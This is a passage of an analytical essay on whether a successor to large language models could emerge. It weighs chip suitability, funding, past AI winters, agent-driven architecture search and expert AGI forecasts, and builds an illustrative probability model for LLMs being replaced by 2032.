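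No library can settle such disputes, because outsiders would need to see the model's prompts and training data. The mathematicians' panel had asked laboratories to disclose the model, the prompts and the compute behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the compute but neither the prompts nor the model's name.

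Formal proof is a way to check whether a result is true. The proof checker Lean will reject a sign error that a referee might miss. But it doesn't check whether the theorem is new, and the formal statement it checks may not be the one mathematicians care about. If a conjecture concerns large numbers but the formal version also allows zero, a program might disprove the formal version with a trivial case. Somebody who knows the field therefore has to read the statement, though not necessarily the proof.

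Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so another laboratory has to repeat the experiment. For an enzyme, that means making it from the published sequence and checking that it does what the discoverers say. Replication would show that the enzyme works, but not whether Claude or the Copenhagen group deserves the credit.

A fairer test of the recombination view could borrow the idea behind CASP. A developer would train an LLM only on text from before a certain date, give it the data that scientists had then, and ask a question that scientists answered later. The model could not retrieve the answer unless later text had slipped into its training data. To test whether the model can form new concepts, the developer should choose a question whose answer required one, such as the measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. A success would be strong evidence against Cao's argument.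 A failure would be hard to interpret, because too little text may survive from before 1948 to train a strong model.

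## Checking whether money, chips and researchers would carry over

If one of these methods gave a convincing result, somebody would still have to scale it up. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects this to be quick because he assumes a laboratory could use the computing power it has already built for LLMs. That assumption is reasonable for some methods but wrong for others. A method may suit the existing chips but lack data, or it may have suitable chips and enough data but nobody willing to fund it.

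### What existing chips do well

Developers train nearly all large models on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. These chips are especially good at multiplying matrices, because the task uses each number fetched from memory many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices uses each number in 1,000 multiplications, whereas adding them uses each number only once, so a chip adding them spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory.

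This preference can determine which research succeeds. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is deep learning, for which researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s. Ordinary processors handled matrix multiplication badly, and deep networks became practical only after people repurposed GPUs from video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

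Capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design that should cope better with rotated objects, may have lost out because of the available hardware. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, so it is expensive to find out whether a large one would work well. Hooker concedes that such cases are hard to prove, since nobody can observe how research would have gone with different chips.

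She estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The most advanced chips probably cost more than that now, but for companies that raise a billion dollars, the main obstacle is now the development time. A method that needed its own chip could not be scaled up within a year of its first good result.

Few of the leading candidates for systems beyond today's large language models need a new kind of chip. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a world model that is itself a transformer, trained partly by diffusion, and the company reports that it improves with more training compute. V-JEPA 2, AIFS and TabPFN are also built around transformers. Odyssey, another start-up that builds world models, runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup*.

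Recurrent designs fit chips less naturally, because an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. Linear attention avoids this problem because its updates are linear, so a chip can compute the combined effect of a block of tokens with a few matrix multiplications. This doesn't work for memories that are deep networks, as in Titans, so developers usually approximate the updates by calculating them for a whole block at once.

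*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for transformers could lead researchers to neglect diffusion models for text. This seems a poor example, since most of those models use transformer layers and fill in many positions at once, which GPUs do well. The problem is the software for running them. An ordinary LLM can store the keys and values of earlier tokens because they never change, but a diffusion model keeps revising its text and has to recompute many of them. MiniMax similarly lost much of the saving from linear attention to immature software.

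Engineers can fix software much faster than chips, though Hooker shows that software has held research back before. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn Lisp or Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Today's standard tools were made for neural networks, so they work for nearly every candidate. Neuromorphic AI is the one clearly at a disadvantage, because by definition it needs different chips.

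### Comparing the money

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first round from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. World Labs raised $1 billion in 2026 and Ineffable Intelligence $1.1 billion, bringing the total for the three start-ups to a little over $3.1 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The three start-ups' total is about 0.4% of that.

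The ratio compares unlike things. The start-ups raised money to spend over several years, mostly on salaries and rented computing, whereas the $725 billion is one year's spending on buildings and equipment. Much of that equipment will run cloud services, advertising and video as well as LLMs. If a successor to LLMs ran well on the same chips, part of the $725 billion would be an investment in that successor too.

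The comparison also leaves out research inside the large companies. Google DeepMind built Genie 3, Dreamer 4 and WeatherNext, and announced in early 2025 that it would make "massive generative models that simulate the world". Transformer reports that Meta then hired the head of that project, Tim Brooks, and that Microsoft is working on models that generate video-game environments. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer to lead its research on architecture. None of these companies publishes what it spends on alternatives to LLMs, so their true share of research spending is unknown, but it is surely well above 0.4%.

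Researchers at a large company aren't guaranteed access to its chips. Former Google employees have said that the company's researchers must navigate internal politics to get computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Alexander goes further, arguing that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works. The projects at Google and Meta show that this claim is too strong, though he may be right that such projects would have to wait for a very large training run.

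*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. If the start-up AMI Labs spent its entire $1.03 billion on computing and divided it the same way, it would have about $100 million for final runs. That split would let it test many ideas and train a fairly large model, but a leading LLM costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. AMI Labs would therefore need more money or a partner to compete at full scale.

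A good result would probably attract both. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs, and Amazon, Nvidia and AMD put money into Odyssey's $310 million round. These companies sell or rent chips, so they gain from any method that needs a lot of chips. They have much less reason to back a method that would run on a single graphics card, as Byrnes thinks the successor to LLMs might.

The start-ups also have limited time. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reports that AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected the company to take about a year to develop anything usable in a product. He has told investors not to expect quick revenue, but they may still lose patience if LLMs keep improving.

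### What happened in earlier busts

If customers paid less for LLMs than investors expect, funding could fall for every kind of AI. AI funding has fallen widely twice before, in periods called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and the government cut most of its support. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also cut back in the 1970s. The second winter began around 1987, when the market collapsed for computers designed to run Lisp, the language of most expert systems.

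The second winter also hurt people who were not building expert systems. Hooker recounts that Thinking Machines, which made a massively parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out. She adds that specialised hardware of that period had no consumer market to sustain it.

Still, some alternatives survived the AI winters. In 1989, during the second one, LeCun and his colleagues combined backpropagation with convolutional networks, the design that later transformed image recognition. They could do this because their experiments were small. Showing today that a method overtakes LLMs at scale takes far more computing, so a funding collapse could harm the search for a successor more than the winters harmed neural networks.

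Other differences make a complete collapse less likely. Before the first AI winter, governments funded nearly all AI research. Before the second, companies were spending heavily too, but specialist makers of Lisp computers, such as Symbolics, had little else to sell. Today businesses use LLMs for everyday work, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their profits from other products and services. Their shareholders could force them to spend less on new data centres, but the existing ones would remain. A glut of chips would make computing cheaper for researchers with other ideas, at least for the few years before the chips became obsolete.

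The best situation for a successor would be if LLMs stopped improving while businesses were still learning to use them, because laboratories would have growing revenue and a strong reason to look for something else. But if investors had paid for abilities that never arrived, the stall itself could trigger a fall in funding, and laboratories would have the same reason to search but less money. A forecaster should therefore treat the chances of a stall and a funding collapse as linked.

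### Researchers and what they work on

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Those figures include salespeople and others who don't do research, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly.

The number of researchers working on methods other than LLMs can rise even as their share falls. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 of whom work on other methods. If it grows 2.5-fold a year for two years, it will have 625 researchers. Even if the share working on other methods drops to 5%, their number rises to about 31. These figures are invented, and there seems to be no good count of how many AI researchers work on anything other than LLMs.

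According to Becher, LeCun has called the enthusiasm for LLMs a distraction from more fundamental research. He has a company to promote, but the concern is reasonable. Students learn the skills employers want, and ideas that only a few dozen people study will develop slowly no matter how many people work on AI overall.

Researchers can also change direction quickly. Transformer describes Google as having been "all-in" on reinforcement learning before 2017, and says that its two AI laboratories scrambled to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced Gemini about a year later, in December 2023. It had a considerable head start because its staff had invented the transformer and already trained large language models. But most of what its other researchers knew about training big networks also transferred, and would transfer again to any successor based on deep learning.

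### Laboratories' measures of automated research

AI systems now do some of the research themselves. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI says that by September 2026 it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. The same month, Anthropic estimated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work. Both measures cover research at companies whose main business is LLMs, so they are weak evidence of how well AI systems would search for a different method.

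If better models produce better research, which produces better models, progress could feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues work out when it would continue to speed up without any growth in staff or computing. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which it improves, and C the capability of the models. Write ε(Y, X) for the percentage change in Y that follows from a 1% rise in X. The condition is

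ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the product is the effect that runs through better models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.3 and the product is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time unless somebody adds people or chips. If AI systems became more helpful and the product rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate even without more people or chips.

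Cunningham and colleagues calculate that feedback is self-sustaining if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual increase is around 9%, so feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They think the effect has been growing, and they call their calculation rough.

They also expect AI to help less with architectures than with work that is quick to check. An agent can measure in minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but it has to train a model to find out whether a new architecture is better. The part that AI helps less with can then limit overall progress. If two parts of a process cost $50 each and agents make one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 to $55, and even making that part free would only reduce the total to $50.

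This loop depends on models getting better, so it would weaken if LLMs stalled. But the laboratories would keep the models they already used as research assistants. The symbolic AI researchers of the 1980s had nothing comparable to help them build neural networks.

### Architectures that AI agents have designed

AI agents have already found some better architectures, within narrow limits. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system that ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention. The system tested its designs at 20 million parameters, about 150 of the better ones at 340 million, and five at 1.3 billion. The best of the five averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet across 14 tests.

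That figure probably overstates the improvement. The new design gained 1.5 points on the eight tests that had guided the search, but only 0.25 on the six new tests. Gated DeltaNet, which human researchers designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored about 0.6 points below DeltaNet in the same comparison, so differences of that size may be mostly noise. An LLM classified just over half of the system's design ideas as coming from human papers.

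Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a much stronger model and far fewer experiments. They gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different written scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering and dynamical systems, and allowed 80 rounds of research. Each copy kept private notes and could read the others' results. The scheduler favoured copies whose ideas had worked but also gave turns to copies it had used less often.

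Their best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a single vector to the usual matrix memory. The vector adds the same information to every lookup, while the matrix's contribution depends on the query. When the memory makes an error, the update first changes the vector to correct as much as it can, then changes the matrix to correct the rest. One agent proposed the vector, and others refined it. One revision updated the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but made retrieval worse, so another agent reversed the order. This work is recognisably research, although it builds on a published idea.

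At 1.3 billion parameters, the design did better than the strongest baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, in every category, but some of its advantage shrank with scale. On tests of finding a detail in a long text, it led by 21 points on the quick version that guided the search, 4 points on the full version at 150 million parameters, and 0.4 points at 1.3 billion. The main comparisons include only other linear-attention designs, so they don't show whether this one would beat a transformer.

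People also set the limits of the search. The agents could change the memory but not the network's depth or width, the training objective or the data. Their designs had to run in parallel, and the system rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline. These rules are sensible for saving money, but they build the hardware lottery into the search, because an idea that suits some future chip would fail before anyone trained it.

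Another experiment suggests how automated research can get stuck. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks on an unusual image-recognition network. A single early idea produced roughly 80% of the gain on one of the main benchmarks. The agent then tried dozens of small, cautious changes with little progress, until people gave it access to research papers and allowed it to make bigger changes.

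Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the agent's rule of keeping a change only if it immediately improved the score. That rule would eliminate the hypothetical method Q from the earlier comparison, which does worse than its rival in a small test but much better at scale. They propose setting aside part of the budget for bold ideas and letting unpromising branches continue for a while. They studied one run of one agent, but their reasoning applies to any search that judges each change by its immediate effect.

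### Whether LLMs could find their own successor

LLMs could plausibly design the next architecture for language models. The work consists of many small experiments with clear scores, which suits LLM agents, and laboratories could repeat the most promising ones at larger scale. By the definition used here, the result would still be an LLM.

A new objective or a new kind of data is harder for agents to develop. Nobody could compare a robot's way of learning with an LLM's using one loss figure, and no agent can quickly record a million hours of people doing housework. Someone also has to decide that the old tests no longer measure the right thing, and people made that kind of decision in the experiments so far. Agents can still write the simulators, the training software and the code for unfamiliar chips, which would let small groups try ideas that once needed a large team. A successor to LLMs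 seems more likely to come from people with a great deal of help from LLMs than from LLMs alone.

### How quickly each candidate could grow

The best recent evidence of how quickly a new design can be scaled up comes from Moonshot AI. It published Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, in October 2025. By July 2026, about nine months later, its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and the same kind of linear attention, was leading a leaderboard. A hybrid like this is an easy case, because it uses the same text and chips as an ordinary LLM. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would happen if a result were good enough for a large laboratory to commit its computing power.

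| Candidate | Existing chips | Data | Could it be scaled within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids and linear attention | Suitable | Text, as for LLMs | Yes |
| Diffusion models for text | Suitable, with new software | Text, as for LLMs | Probably |
| Memories that update while running | Usable, with approximations | Few records of months of work | Possibly |
| World models that generate scenes | Suitable | Plenty of ordinary video | Probably |
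| World models for household robots | Suitable | First-person video and robot data are scarce | No |
| Learning without human data | Suitable | Good simulators for games, mathematics and code | Only where simulators exist |
| Neuromorphic systems | Unsuitable | Depends on the task | No |

Scarce data is a more common obstacle than unsuitable chips, and money does not remove it immediately. If a company paid 10,000 people to film themselves for two hours a day, it would have a million hours of video in 50 days. Recording what robots do when they touch things takes longer, because somebody has to build and maintain the robots.

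Specialised systems depend much less on any of this. AIFS is cheap to train, ECMWF's member governments pay for it, and its data come from weather stations and satellites that would operate even if nobody bought LLMs. XGBoost runs on an ordinary computer. A funding collapse could delay a successor to LLMs for years without stopping work on specialised systems.

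## Putting probabilities on the claim

A single probability for "progress beyond LLMs" would cover both weather models that already work and a successor to LLMs that nobody has built. The claims that other systems will coexist with LLMs, replace them or be necessary therefore need separate forecasts. Most published opinion is about AGI, and its implications for each claim depend on the exact wording of the question.

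### What 76% of researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers, along with a survey of 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the widely quoted figure that 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

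The survey question gave no date, so the result doesn't support the statement in Mezha's *Researchers warn* that AGI "is still a long way off". Someone who thinks AGI needs one more idea, and expects it in 2028, would also have answered "unlikely". The result also doesn't mean that LLMs are useless, since a system can be very useful without being AGI. In the same survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

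The result also doesn't particularly support LeCun. "Existing approaches" includes today's world models and robot controllers, so someone who doubted all of them would have given the same answer.

The share of people who find something unlikely also differs from the probability that it won't happen. If, to use invented numbers, the 76% gave scaling a 20% chance on average and the other 24% gave it a 70% chance, the average over everyone would be 0.76 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.7, or about 32%. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may describe only the people most interested in AGI. They also answered before any of the 2026 results described earlier.

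A newer survey shows that researchers can believe AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough without believing it is far off. The news site Cybernews questioned a small sample of 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 19 of the 103 respondents must hold both views.

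Demis Hassabis told an interviewer that there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, and that existing techniques might otherwise reach AGI "with some innovation", according to Transformer. In an interview that CMSWire carried, he said that if pushed he would lean towards needing new ideas. Developers might add the missing ideas to LLMs, so neither remark is a prediction that LLMs will be replaced.

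### When forecasters expect AGI

Estimated dates differ by decades between surveys. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues to take a survey, and about 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

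In the more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction, when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

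The forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes predictions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will be developed. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast | When asked | Milestone | Median date |
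|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
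| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The AI Impacts dates for tasks and for occupations are 56 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks. The researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap, but they think differences in definition and wording contribute to it. A forecaster who relies on either date could therefore be wrong by decades because of how the question was worded.

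The median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, assuming the chance rises steadily between the dates the experts gave.

The panel may also be too cautious. It expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours by 2030. If the length of task that models can complete has kept doubling about every four months, they reached eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

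Lifland and colleagues may have gone too far in the other direction. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* pushed back the group's predicted date for fully automated coding by about three to five years. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead) moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast came days after METR's report on Anthropic and relies heavily on it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

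The State of AI Report's prediction for the next 12 months is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the prediction can't be scored because it has no definition. The report did grade its own ten predictions for the previous year, rating two right, five partly right and three wrong.

### Coexistence

In the everyday sense, coexistence is close to certain, because it is already true of weather forecasting and biology.

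The dated question proposed earlier sets a condition that is much harder to meet, a 20% cut in errors in two of four fields. If the chances are 50% for weather forecasting, 50% for protein design, 40% for driving and 20% for robotic handling, and the fields are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 12%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 35%, which leaves 53% for two or more. The figure for robotic handling is lower because many of the best controllers are built on LLMs and would probably be disqualified.

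These inputs are illustrative, but they show how someone can be nearly sure of a claim and still give the question about even odds. Much of the doubt is about the 20% margin and whether anyone will run an independent trial. Requiring success in only one field would raise the probability to 88%. The fields aren't fully independent, since a fall in funding could hurt both driving and robotics.

### Replacement by 2032

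To estimate the chance that large language models will be replaced, the forecaster can keep the earlier wording and move the deadline to 31 December 2032. The leading model would have to be trained mainly on something other than next-token prediction. The markets on the Rush–Frankle wager don't help much with this estimate, because a transformer trained mainly by diffusion would meet that condition and still be a transformer.

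There are two ways it could happen. LLMs could stall and a successor overtake them, or a successor could overtake LLMs that are still improving. This gives

P = s × p + (1 − s) × q

where s is the chance that LLMs stall by the end of 2029, p the chance of a successor by 2032 if they do, and q the chance of one if they don't. The earlier definition of a stall, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, works here.

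With s = 0.3, p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the first route contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total is 0.29.

All the inputs in the table are illustrative. LeCun has not published numbers like these, so his row is a guess at what someone who shared his view might choose.

| View | s | p | q | Replacement by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 29% |
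| LLM optimist | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6% |
| LLM optimist who expects AI to find a better method | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 40% |
| LeCun's view | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 35% |
| Doubts both LLMs and the alternatives | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 7% |

Replacement is only slightly more likely on LeCun's view than in the starting example, because his remark at Brown supports modest values of p and q. The table may also set his s too high. Even if he is right that LLMs will never reach human level, their benchmark scores could keep climbing, which would not count as a stall under this definition.

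The ordinary optimist and the doubter reach almost the same probability for opposite reasons. If LLMs stalled in 2028, the optimist would have to raise the forecast to 30%, and the doubter only to 10%. Publishing only the final number would hide this difference, so forecasters should also publish their inputs.

Someone optimistic about LLMs can still expect them to be replaced. If they agree with Lifland and colleagues that AI will soon outperform human researchers, they might expect AI to find something better than LLMs. In the table, that belief changes only q, from 0.05 to 0.40, which raises the resulting probability from 6% to 40%.

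### Where the inputs come from

Evidence about limits mainly affects s. Comparisons of new methods with LLMs affect both p and q. Money, chips and data affect how quickly anyone could scale up a successor. They matter especially for p, because a stall could reduce funding.

It helps to split p, the probability of a successor after a stall, by whether funding holds. Suppose that probability is 60% if funding holds and 20% if it collapses, and that a stall brings a 25% risk of collapse. Then p is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, as in the starting example. If the risk of collapse were 50%, p would fall to 0.4 and the probability of replacement to 26%.

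The rate calculations from past changes of method are a check on the final answer. Extended to 2032, with two years allowed for scaling up, they give a 31% chance of a change as large as the transformer if the record starts in 2017, and 13% if it starts in 1967. Replacement as worded here also requires a change of training objective, so the lower part of that range seems more appropriate.

The starting example's 29% therefore looks high. Progress has not slowed, which is a reason to lower s, and diffusion needs a lot of compute, which is a reason to lower q. Halving both, to s = 0.15 and q = 0.1, gives 16%. That is still a judgement, but it fits the evidence better.

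### The input that matters most

In the starting example, raising s or p by 0.1 adds three percentage points to the answer, while raising q by 0.1 adds seven. Because q is weighted by (1 − s), it matters more than p for anyone who thinks a stall is less than 50% likely. On LeCun's view, p matters four times as much as q.

The inputs also differ in how uncertain they are. Taking the starting example and moving one input at a time across the range in the table gives these results:

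- Moving q from 0.03 to 0.40 takes the answer from 17% to 43%.
- Moving s from 0.05 to 0.80 takes it from about 22% to 44%.
- Moving p from 0.10 to 0.50 takes it from 17% to 29%.

q has the largest effect on both measures. A forecaster would usually learn more from asking whether anything could overtake LLMs that keep improving than from asking whether LLMs will stall, which is what most public argument is about. If p and q were equal, s wouldn't matter.

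### Updating on METR's November report

Suppose a forecaster settled on s = 0.3 before 5 November 2026, when METR reported faster progress at Anthropic and no sign of a bottleneck in the coming year. How surprising the report is depends on whether a stall is coming. The forecaster might give it a 70% chance if there will be no stall by 2029, and 40% if there will be one. The second figure isn't very low, because progress can be fast shortly before a stall. Bayes' rule then gives

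s after the report = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.61 ≈ 0.20

With p and q unchanged, a report that greatly changed some people's forecasts of AGI lowers the probability of replacement only slightly, from 29% to 26%.

Even that small fall might be wrong. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. If AI is speeding up research that much, it could also speed up the search for a successor. Raising q from 0.20 to 0.24 would bring the answer back to 29%.

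Someone who had already lowered s because of Anthropic's public scores should update by less, since part of METR's evidence is the same rise in scores and shouldn't be counted twice.

### Necessity

Hassabis's estimate is more useful for the necessity claim, which requires both that big ideas are missing and that developers can't add them to a model that first learns by predicting text. His 50% covers only the first condition. On the second, traders in Manifold's small market leaned towards additions to transformers. If additions have a 60% chance of being enough, the necessity claim has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Even treating the AAAI figure as a 76% probability that ideas are missing, which would be a mistake, gives only 30%.

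Someone with LeCun's view might put 95% on missing ideas and 90% on LLMs being unable to absorb them, which gives 86%. Most of the difference from 20% comes from the second number, so experiments that add world models or continual learning to LLMs are especially relevant to this claim.

If LLMs fail the 2035 desk-work test, how strongly that supports necessity depends on how soon the forecaster had expected them to pass. Take a forecaster who starts with a 20% chance that necessity is true. If they thought LLMs had a 75% chance of passing by 2035 should necessity be false, failure raises their estimate to 50%. If they had put that chance at 20%, it rises only to 24%.

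The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are closer to the second case. Their answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though their standard for AGI is much harder to meet than this test. Lifland and colleagues expect much faster progress, so a failure in 2035 should change their minds far more.

### Five observations to look for in 2027

Each threshold below applies to the end of 2027 and, like the other numbers here, is a choice.

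1. **Slow progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index.** If the best score rises by less than five points during the year while the compute for the largest training run at least doubles, s should go up. That is about the pace that defines a stall. A rise of 14 points or more, in line with the recent trend, should lower s.
2. **A different kind of model near the top.** If a model that used less than half of its pretraining compute to predict the next token enters the top ten of Arena's overall text leaderboard, q should go up sharply, and so should p.
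3. **An advantage that grows with scale.** The evidence should be an independent comparison over at least a thousandfold range of compute. If a method with a different objective beats a well-tuned transformer at 10²² FLOP or more, and its compute-equivalent gain is still rising, both p and q should go up, even if no product uses the method yet.
4. **LLMs that learn on the job.** If an LLM with fixed weights achieves 50% of the possible gain from experience in Asawa and colleagues' tests, about double the best result so far, p and q should go down, because a successor would have less to offer. The necessity estimate should fall too.
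5. **A fall in investment.** If Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spend at least 20% less on capital projects in the third quarter of 2027 than a year earlier, p should go down. This applies even if LLMs have stalled, since a successor would then have to compete for less money.

A forecaster should also lower q when a possible sign of a successor doesn't appear. Suppose a new kind of model has a 10% chance of entering Arena's top ten in 2027, and that this would raise q from 0.20 to 0.40. If no such model enters, q should fall to about 0.18, because 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.18 is about 0.20. Someone who raised q after every promising result but never lowered it after a year without one would drift towards predicting a successor whatever happened.
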